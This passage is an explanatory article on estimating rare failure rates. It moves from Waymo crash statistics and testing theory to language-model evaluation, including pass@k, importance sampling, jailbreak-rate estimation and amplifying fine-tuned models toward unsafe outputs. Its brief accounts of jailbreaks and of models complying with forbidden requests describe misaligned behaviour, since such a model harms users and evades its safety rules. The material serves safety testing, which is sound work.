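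### Waymo's crash record

Crashes that injure someone are much more common than fatal ones, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside a human benchmark, the rate of the same kind of crash among passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same areas. The comparison covers surface streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

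The next table covers the 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The ranges are 95% intervals that treat the human rate as exact, because it comes from billions of miles.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
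| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 13 | 286 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Three serious crashes are enough to show a large difference because human drivers would have had about 58. Confirming a 20% reduction from so few expected crashes would take luck.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of the peer-reviewed papers in which Waymo staff found similar results over fewer miles. In one, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the benchmark over 7.1 million miles. In the other, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues divided the crashes from 56.7 million miles into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

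The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police (95% interval 60–75%) and 81% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo's remaining crashes are a different mix from those of human drivers. Almost half of its injury crashes involve one vehicle running into the back of another, where the reduction is only 48%. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, because better driving does less to prevent those crashes. Even the 40% reduction is uncertain, since its interval ran from 65% less often to 3% more often.

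#### Outcomes that are still too rare

Some types of crash are too rare to compare even after 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, a difference that could easily be chance. In the smaller data set that Teoh and colleagues used, the cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists. Their rate was 19% above the human rate, but the interval ran from 62% below it to 269% above.

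Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. In the cities and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. This is about twice the rate in the RAND study, partly because it counts every vehicle involved rather than people killed. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but average human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none over the same distance.

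At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo could show that its rate was lower only if its cars had been involved in no more than one. Its cars had three crashes in the "serious injury or death" category, which includes any fatal ones, so the number of fatal crashes is probably between zero and three. A few more quarters at its current mileage may be enough to show whether Waymo prevents deaths.

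### Objections to the human benchmark

Statistical intervals account for chance but not for bias in the comparison, such as differences in how crashes are reported. Until June 2025, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report any physical contact, while human drivers leave about 32% of injury crashes unreported. Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this underreporting. Teoh and colleagues instead read the reports of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged that a reasonable person would or might have told the police about only 159 (22%). Their judgements were subjective, but they didn't need to estimate how many crashes people fail to report.

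Waymo's benchmark is also much higher, at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles compared with 1.49 for Teoh and colleagues. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. The gap is widest in San Francisco, where the two figures are 6.71 and 1.27.

Comparing Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 with the lower benchmark would give a reduction of 55% instead of 82%. The 55% figure understates the reduction, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police. The choice of benchmark changes the size of Waymo's advantage a good deal but does not remove it.

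Another objection is that the average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so a robotaxi could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. According to *Better Than Whom?*, an essay on these standards, Koopman proposes comparing robotaxis with a "careful and competent" driver. Waymo replies that its benchmark measures the effect of replacing the driving that actually happens, and that nobody records how many miles people drive sober. Insurance claims over about 25 million miles provide a partial answer. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment.

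Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but this cannot explain most of Waymo's reduction in injuries. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 had nobody inside. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries.

Crash rates leave out failures that don't involve a collision. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) describes a Waymo car that held up an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved the car. During its first nine months in Austin, Waymo called the emergency services almost 100 times for passengers who had passed out or could not get out. A threshold that covers such events needs a separate count of them and a separate benchmark.

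None of these results applies to other robotaxi companies. They have to report crashes to the federal government, but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage for a comparison. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that without a measure of exposure, crash counts can't separate how well a system drives from how much it drives.

### Why testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates

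Some uses have much stricter limits than driving. The strictest European limit for vertical take-off aircraft is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that an aircraft meets this limit takes 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

Two papers from 1993 made this a standard result in software engineering. In one, Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing can measure the failure rates required of life-critical software. They also rejected testing several independently written versions of a program to a modest standard and multiplying their failure rates. The versions might fail together, and showing that they almost never do would take as much testing as measuring the required failure rate directly.

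Littlewood and Strigini considered what a clean record says about the future. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and that beforehand every failure rate seemed equally plausible. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is then

t / (t + s).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. For a 99.9% chance of a failure-free year, it would already need to have run for 999 years without failing.

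### Adding evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have proved that its emergency braking works as designed, or run it at length in simulation. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates the prior with the test results. But when the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a prior in full detail.

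Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who in Zhao and colleagues' version states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal ε. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the system.

If the test produces no failures, this worst prior has only two possible rates. The system either just meets the goal, with probability θ, or is just worse than the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out, with probability 1 − θ. After n clean miles, the odds in favour of the good rate are

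θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

Setting these odds to 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence, gives the mileage needed:

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

In the worked example, p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the goal is a rate 100 times lower.

| Belief before testing that the goal has been met | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
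| 90% | 69 million |

The row for 50% comes from the formula, and the other two are examples from Zhao and colleagues. A strong prior belief cuts the RAND distance of 275 million miles by three-quarters, but a weak one increases it. An assessor who is already 95% sure needs no road testing, so the result is reliable only if the prior belief is well justified.

The method requires much more testing after a failure. With a prior belief of 90%, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because, under what is now the worst prior, a system that meets the goal is almost perfect, so one death is strong evidence that the system doesn't meet it.

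Failure-free miles alone also cannot support a claim of a failure rate below ε, however many there are. Zhao and colleagues say that justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the reliability now expected of driverless cars "remains an unsolved problem". They see most promise in simple safety subsystems without machine learning, because engineers can check those with conventional methods.

### How software updates weaken a record

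All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but retraining can introduce new faults, so a failure-free test record may not apply to the next version. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* says that evidence "expires" when the model, its data or its tools change.

Waymo's published figures combine all its software versions. Waymo defends this as normal practice in vehicle safety research, because dividing the miles among versions would leave too few for each. Its cars drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If it released a new version every month, the rule of three would give a version with no serious crashes that month an upper limit of 0.18 serious crashes per million miles, which is barely below the human benchmark of 0.21 and well above the combined rate of 0.01.

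The old version's record is still useful if most updates change little, but even a small chance of a bad update matters. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of making serious crashes 100 times as common and otherwise changes nothing. The expected crash rate after an update is then about twice the old one, no matter how many miles the old version drove. Testing the new version before release lowers that 1% chance. Waymo says it evaluates every new version against set criteria for this purpose and later uses the crash record to check whether the process works.

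Some statistical models extend the trend in past failures to predict the reliability of a system that keeps changing. Zhao and colleagues applied eight of them to 51 months of Waymo's test data, in which human supervisors took over 528 times. After the predictions were corrected for past errors, most of the models gave a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles until the next takeover. Such predictions are useful for planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues advise against using the models to show that a system is safe, because an update could make the failure rate much higher and the predictions would not reflect it until the next failure.

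### Repeated trials with language models

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Testers therefore often run each task several times. The extra runs show how consistent the model is on those tasks, but add less information about its performance on other tasks.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If testers run each task m times, and the results of two runs of the same task have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth about

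n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 tasks, 20 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, 2,000 runs are worth about 190. If none of them failed, the upper limit on the failure rate in use would be about 1.6%, not the 0.15% that the rule of three gives for 2,000 independent trials.

#### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers summarise repeated runs in several ways. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent run, then over k runs

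chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

chance of success every time = p^k.

Researchers often write the chance of at least one success in k attempts as pass@k, and the chance that all k attempts succeed as pass^k. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, pass@8 is almost 100%, while pass^8 is 43%.

At-least-once success is the right measure when something can reliably identify a successful attempt, as a proof checker can in mathematics. If every attempt needs to succeed, as when an agent handles refunds for eight customers with the same problem, the right measure is all-k success.

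The choice can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 85% of the tasks and always fails on the other 15%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 85% |
| At least one success in 8 runs | Almost 100% | 85% |
| Success in all 8 runs | 43% | 85% |

Agent A has the higher average, but agent B is nearly twice as likely to get a task right eight times in a row. Testers therefore have to calculate all-k success for each task and then average the results, rather than raise the average success rate to the power k. Agent B is also easier to use safely, because a user can learn which tasks not to give it.

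Estimating p from a few runs and raising the estimate to the power k also gives too high a figure. If c of n runs succeed, an unbiased estimate is the share of sets of k runs, chosen from the n, in which every run succeeded, C(c, k)/C(n, k). For nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, this is 50%, while 0.9^5 is 59%.

#### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long skilled people take over each task, then fits a curve to the agent's success rate:

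P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and s describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success probability to 80% gives a task length of h/4^(1/s).

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best agents at the time, had a 50% task length of about an hour and an 80% task length of about 15 minutes. Newer models have much longer task lengths, but these figures show how much task length depends on the required success rate. The fourfold difference corresponds to s = 1. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the agent would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds, and 99.9% only on those that take less than four seconds.

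The curve may well not hold at 99% success. Measuring that rate takes hundreds of short tasks, and a few faulty tasks or scoring errors would distort the result. If an agent instead had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its 99% length would be about a seventieth of its 50% length, rather than a ninety-ninth. On either assumption, an agent can have a long task length at 50% success and a very short one at the reliability many uses need.

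A 50% success rate also does not mean that the agent has an even chance on each task of that length. It may always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest, like agent B. Distinguishing these two cases requires repeated runs of the same task.

### Failures that a few repeats miss

After five runs of a task with no failures, the exact 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still 45%. The approximation 3/n is too rough for so few runs and gives 60%. A prompt that produces a bad answer 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing five runs and a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150.

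In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured how many failures go unseen this way. They gave two small language models 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark and counted unsafe answers as failures. They ran every prompt five times, and then 150 times in a separate test.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
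| Unsafe answers, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed within 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate, because estimation errors on individual prompts cancelled out over thousands of prompts. Identifying which prompts could fail took more runs. For Qwen, about half the prompts that failed in the longer test had looked safe after five runs.

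Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which apparently safe prompts to run more times. They trained a classifier on the results of the five-run test, using the wording and meaning of each prompt. It scored only prompts from groups it had not trained on. The 10% of prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random choice. Picking the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed worked almost as well for Qwen.

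Some of the hidden failures may be scoring errors. An automated judge labelled the answers, and its labels matched a human reader's on 80% of a sample of 200. If a judge wrongly marked one safe answer in 1,000 as unsafe, a prompt that never produced an unsafe answer would have a 14% chance of at least one apparent failure in 150 runs. Checking the flagged answers by hand would show how many of the 790 prompts really fail.

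Three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were also outside the riskiest tenth of the ranking. Even after 150 runs without a failure, a prompt's failure rate could be as high as 2%. At that rate, a product that answers the same question a million times a day would give 20,000 bad answers daily, so measuring rates that low calls for methods that need fewer trials.

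## Estimating failure rates too low to count

Almost all the information about a low failure rate comes from the failures, so direct testing spends most of its effort on successes. If a system fails with probability p and testers run n independent trials, the standard error of the measured rate (the typical size of its chance error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). Measuring a rate of 10^−5, or one in 100,000, with a standard error of 10^−6 therefore takes

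n ≈ p/(standard error)² = 10^−5/10^−12 = 10^7

trials. Those ten million trials produce only about 100 failures. A rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials for the same relative precision.

### Importance sampling

Testers who suspect where a system fails can test those cases more often, then correct for having done so. Let P(x) be the share of real use made up of input x, and f(x) the probability that the system fails on it. The failure rate is

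μ = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × f(x) × P(x)/Q(x),

where Q is any other way of choosing inputs. The right-hand side is the average of f(x) × P(x)/Q(x) over inputs drawn from Q. Testers can therefore draw n inputs from Q, record y = 1 for each failure and y = 0 for each success, and calculate

estimate = (1/n) Σ y_i × P(x_i)/Q(x_i).

The ratio P/Q is the input's weight. An input that is 100 times as common in the test as in real use has a weight of 1/100. The estimate is right on average as long as every input on which the system can fail has some chance of appearing in the test.

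Suppose one request in 1,000 to a booking assistant involves a leap day. The assistant fails on 10% of these requests and never on any others, so its true failure rate is 0.01%. The testers suspect that leap days cause failures but are not sure, so they run 5,000 tests on leap-day requests and 5,000 on other requests.

| | Leap-day requests | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 0.1% | 99.9% |
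| Share of tests | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Expected failures | 500 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.01%, with a standard error of about 4% of the estimate. Ten thousand randomly chosen requests would produce one failure on average, and matching this precision with random sampling would take about 5.3 million requests.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) proves that the best distribution Q for choosing test inputs is proportional to P(x) × √f(x), where P(x) is the probability of input x in normal use and f(x) is the probability that the system fails on it. If two inputs are equally common but the system fails 100 times as often on one of them, that one should get ten times as many tests. Nobody knows f(x) beforehand, so the practical problem is to learn a good Q from a limited number of tests.

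### How arithmetic failures cluster

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applies importance sampling to three small language models solving school arithmetic. The researchers took nine word problems and replaced the names, objects and numbers with variables. In one problem, the model is told how many balls a juggler has, what fraction are golf balls and what fraction of those are blue, and must work out how many golf balls are blue. Changing the values of the variables produced about 100,000 versions of each problem. The researchers defined the failure rate as the probability that a model answers incorrectly when every version is equally likely to be chosen.

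The researchers took a majority vote among 4 to 24 answers to each problem and counted a wrong result or a tie as a failure. Voting removes many one-off slips and leaves the mistakes a model makes repeatedly.

Those repeated mistakes often involved a single value. On the juggling problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the blue fraction was 2/7, one of 31 possible fractions. In one example, the model correctly found that there were 84 golf balls, then calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. One value also accounted for 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures on a problem about sugar and water, and 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's on a problem about harvesting fruit. Failures on some other problems were spread much more evenly across values.

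#### Learning where to test

The researchers used the cross-entropy method to find failure-prone values automatically:

1. Start with every value of each variable equally likely.
2. Draw a set of problems from the current Q and record the failures.
3. Weight each failure by P/Q, and calculate what share of the weighted failures contains each value.
4. Move the probabilities in Q a tenth of the way towards these shares.
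5. Repeat from step 2 for ten rounds.

If 2/7 accounts for 82% of failures and each round measures this share accurately, ten rounds raise the probability of 2/7 in the test from 3% to about 55%. The method adjusts each variable separately, so it can only roughly represent a failure that needs a particular combination of values.

A learned Q may make some inputs so unlikely that a single failure on one of them would have an enormous weight. The researchers therefore mixed Q with the original distribution:

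Q_mixed = (1 − λ)Q + λP.

Since Q_mixed is always at least λP, no weight can exceed 1/λ. The tested λ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 limit the weights to 10, about 3.3 and 2, respectively.

#### Savings and limits

For Gemini on the fruit problem with 16 votes, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. For every other pairing of model and problem, the saving was at most a factor of about 17, and for several there was almost none. With four votes instead of 16, the saving on the fruit problem almost disappeared. The figures also compare the most efficient sample sizes, which a tester would not know beforehand.

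The estimates were precise enough to separate models that would look equal on an ordinary test. On a problem about the lengths of sea creatures, with 16 votes, the failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen, about 2.4 times the rate for gpt-oss-20b. A test of 1,000 problems would usually show zero or one failure for each model.

Despite the paper's title, the lowest failure rate it measured was 0.017%, which is between three and four nines of reliability. For nine pairings of model and problem, the researchers found no failures in 100,000 problems. The cross-entropy method needs failures to learn from, so in these cases testers have only the upper limit on the failure rate that any failure-free test gives.

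The inputs were also unusually convenient. Each problem had few enough versions that the researchers could test them all, store 16 to 40 answers to each version, and simulate further tests by drawing from the stored answers. They could then check their estimates against a known failure rate. Real requests have no fixed list of variables, and nobody knows exactly how often each request occurs.

### Subset simulation

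When a test has only two outcomes, a narrow escape counts the same as an easy success. Subset simulation makes use of narrow escapes by splitting a rare failure into a chain of less rare events. For a car, the chain might be coming within ten metres of a pedestrian, within three metres, within one metre and finally hitting the pedestrian. If the events are E_1, E_2 and so on, then

P(failure) = P(E_1) × P(E_2 given E_1) × … × P(failure given the last event before it).

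Five steps with a probability of one in ten each give a failure rate of 10^−5. With 20,000 tests at each step, that takes 100,000 tests instead of ten million. The procedure is:

1. Run a set of random cases and score how close each came to failure.
2. Set a threshold that only the closest tenth exceed.
3. Make small random changes to those cases, keeping only changes that leave the score above the threshold, until there is a full set again.
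4. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches failure, then multiply the shares that passed each step.

The method needs a score that rises as failure gets closer. For a collision, the score can be based on distance, but there is no obvious measure of how close a chatbot came to giving dangerous advice. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score from examples. A neural network converts each case into a list of numbers, and a "ruler" measures how close that list is to the lists for known failures.

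Wang and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits, estimating how often small random changes to an image would change a classifier's answer. A million direct trials on each of 100 images gave an average rate of 0.403%. The five best rulers gave averages between 0.402% and 0.403%, while a conventional version of subset simulation gave 0.964%, 2.4 times the true rate. They attribute that error to badly set thresholds. The result shows that a learned score can work, but a rate of 0.4% is high enough to count directly.

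The second test concerned jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules. The ruler could not identify jailbreaks exactly, so Wang and colleagues estimated the probability of a related event A, a score above a chosen threshold, and converted it:

P(jailbreak) = P(A) × precision/recall.

Precision is the share of cases in A that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that fall in A. Both come from labelled examples. The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the test cannot establish that the method is accurate to within 2.6%. The error was about 42% on a different style of attack, for which precision and recall were not measured again.

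The jailbreaks were also rare only because Wang and colleagues assumed that few users were attackers. They multiplied the attacks' success rate, which was 5–25%, by an assumed share of attackers, such as one in 1,000 users. The experiment therefore did not test whether the method could find a failure that almost never happens.

They also prove that, under the method's assumptions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times the true value. This limits overestimates, but a safety case needs a limit on underestimates, which the result does not provide.

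#### Searching inside the model

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply a similar splitting method to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading text. They estimate how often small models rank a particular token as the most likely next one, for probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Importance sampling over input texts often finds no text that produces such a token, so its estimate is zero. Changing the activations directly avoids this search, but the estimate then depends on a fitted model of which activations normally occur.

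When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the strongest older one on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the wider goal of this research as estimating the probability of bad behaviour without first finding inputs that cause it.

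### Making a fine-tuned model fail more often

Another approach changes the model instead of the inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to make deliberately unsafe versions of a model, sample their answers to a given prompt and reweight the results. This method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000.

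If fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, has made a failure rarer, reversing its effect should make the failure more common again and so provide a ready-made unsafe version of the model. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) used a path between a model and a less safe variant to estimate rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) developed the idea so that testers need to label outputs at only one point on the path.

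Their running example is a model that writes one line of code to compare two secret passwords. The safe version takes the same time whatever the passwords are. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can reveal information about the secret. Two thousand attempts typically produce no failures before or after fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether it helped.

**Amplify.** At each step, the method combines the next-token probabilities of the base model and the fine-tuned model:

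p_α ∝ p_base × (p_base/p_tuned)^α.

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 gives the base model. Values above zero continue past the base model, in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning.

As α rises, the logarithm of the failure rate first increases roughly in a straight line, then levels off as nearly every output fails. To find the highest α before the line bends, the method measures how far the amplified model's outputs have moved from the base model's, which doesn't require labeling failures. In the password example, this gave α = 4.5.

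**Estimate.** Testers then label one batch of 1,024 outputs at that α. In the example, 124 of them failed, or about 12%. The same batch also gives the slope of the line. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of p_α(y) over all failing outputs y, so

d ln P/dα = Σ [p_α(y)/P(α)] × d ln p_α(y)/dα.

The term in square brackets is the probability of output y among failures. The slope is therefore the average, over failing outputs, of how quickly each output's log-probability changes with α, which can be calculated from the two models' token probabilities. If the slope were 1.5, going back from α = 4.5 would give a failure rate of 0.014% for the base model (α = 0) and 0.003% for the fine-tuned model (α = −1).

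Reichherzer and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, the lowest of which was a few in 100,000. Thirty-seven estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. For short expressions such as the password comparison, the typical error was a factor of 1.36. A version of importance sampling that used labels to choose its sampling model had a smaller typical error, a factor of 1.19, but needed about four times as many labels. The two methods generated a similar total number of outputs, because ALE generates most of its outputs in the unlabelled search.

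The method therefore helps most when checking an output takes a lot of work. It requires the full token probabilities of both models, which outsiders usually cannot get for commercial models. The experiments used one model with eight billion parameters and fixed prompts for short pieces of code, so they do not show how often the model would fail across the prompts that users write.

### Accelerated testing of simulated driving

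Researchers used importance sampling on driving simulators years before they applied it to language models. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated a two-kilometre stretch of Californian motorway with five other cars. They used the cross-entropy method to learn traffic conditions in which the tested car came closest to a collision. In these conditions, the other cars boxed it in and those behind it drove 20% faster. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random traffic, with the largest increases for the rarest events.

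The cross-entropy method could learn from near misses there because the simulator measured the time to collision. Uesato and colleagues studied a case where each attempt was recorded only as a failure or a success. Their simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so learning to predict its failures from its own falls would have taken longer than training it. They instead trained a failure predictor on data from earlier, weaker versions of the policy, which fell more often. This works if the weaker versions fail in the same kinds of situation as the final one.

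In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the cars around the vehicle being tested to make dangerous moves at selected moments. Most moments in traffic provide no information about crashes, so the researchers used only the critical ones for training. The next table gives the number of tests needed to reach a set precision.

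| Test | Random conditions | Accelerated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues: simulated car | 11,000 | 750 | About 14 times |
| Uesato and colleagues: simulated humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |
| Feng and colleagues: two-lane motorway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Feng and colleagues: roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

Across all their tests, Feng and colleagues claim a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The reductions in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because the required precision differed and rarer failures allow larger reductions. In random traffic, Feng's simulated car crashed about once in six million 400-metre drives. The counts also exclude the simulation needed to train the other cars.

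Finding one failure is much easier than estimating how often failures happen, because a search can stop at the first weakness it finds, while an estimate has to include all the important ones. Uesato and colleagues found a first failure with 198 times fewer attempts for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid, far larger reductions than those in the table.

### Precise estimates that are wrong

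The confidence interval around an importance-sampling estimate usually comes from the variation among the test results. A kind of failure that never appeared in the tests adds nothing to that variation, so the interval can be narrow even when the estimate is far too low.

Suppose the booking assistant above also fails on one in 10,000 ordinary requests, so that its true failure rate is about 0.02%. The 5,000 tests of ordinary requests have a 61% chance of containing no failure. In that case the estimate is typically 0.01%, with a 95% interval of about 0.009% to 0.011%. If one ordinary failure appears, it counts as much as 999 leap-day failures and raises the estimate to about 0.03%.

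Mixing in the original distribution limits such jumps but does not guarantee that the tests will find the failure. With 10,000 tests and λ = 0.1, only about 1,000 tests come from the original distribution. If a failure mode occurs once in 10,000 requests and the learned Q never samples it, there is a 90% chance that it will not appear in any of those 1,000 tests.

Reichherzer and colleagues observed this problem on longer pieces of code, where a model can make the same security mistake in several ways. They compared the extrapolated estimate with one made by reweighting the same amplified outputs. The next table shows four of their 12 cases. Overlap is the share of directly counted failures whose code also appeared among the amplified failures.

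| Directly counted rate | Overlap | Extrapolated estimate, relative to count | Reweighted estimate, relative to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the top row, the reweighted estimate was about 1% of the counted rate, and its 95% interval was only 0.8% to 2% of that rate. The amplified model failed often, but never by writing the code that the fine-tuned model wrote when it failed. Reweighting works well when the overlap is high, but a tester can't measure the overlap without the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

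Comparing estimates from two methods can reveal some of these errors. In the top row, the extrapolated estimate was 100 times the reweighted one, which would warn a tester that something was wrong. But agreement between the methods is weak evidence that either is accurate. In the second row, both estimates were too low, by factors of 8 and 24.

Training the sampler badly can also make the estimated failure rate too low. When Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding cars on data the cars generated while learning to drive more dangerously, the tests underestimated the crash rate. The researchers avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed driving policy.

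#### When the assumed conditions are wrong

Even a sampler that finds every failure estimates the rate only for the distribution P that the testers assumed. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as simulated ones, the estimate of crashes caused by cutting in will be about ten times too low. Running more simulations will narrow the confidence interval but won't correct this error. The same applies to language models. If 2/7 came up ten times as often as each of the other fractions in the juggling problem, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate would be about 6.5 times as high as the estimate, even though the model had not changed.

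O'Kelly and colleagues say that their crash probability is meaningful only if testers can estimate how real traffic behaves. They trained their simulated drivers on recordings of ordinary motorway traffic. Other researchers had checked this type of driver model against real lane changes and hard braking, which are common enough to compare. Behaviour in the last seconds before a crash matters more to the estimate but is much harder to check. Even if a simulator gives the wrong crash rate, engineers can still use it to find and fix dangerous situations.

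## Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Importance sampling works by making failures common enough to count. But before a release, a developer may have a few thousand test results with no failures and need to forecast failures over billions of requests. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chatbot that complies with a forbidden request on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts after release would contain about 100. Schwarzer and Niekum add that provoking severe failures can be dangerous, even in a test.

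If a system passes a million tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate of three per million, which still allows 30,000 failures over ten billion prompts. Forecasting methods are meant to extract more information from the same tests by measuring how close the system came to failing each one.

### Elicitation probabilities

A language model that refuses a request nine times may comply on the tenth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows an unwanted behaviour. If testers ran two requests once each, one with a 0.03% chance of producing dangerous instructions and the other with a one-in-a-billion chance, the model would almost certainly refuse both. Their elicitation probabilities show that the model is 300,000 times as likely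 to fail on the first.

Testers can measure the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a request by sampling many answers to it, which is slow when failures are rare. They can instead choose one harmful sentence and calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities. This takes a single pass through the model and works for tiny probabilities, but it misses harmful answers with different wording.

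### Extrapolating from the highest values

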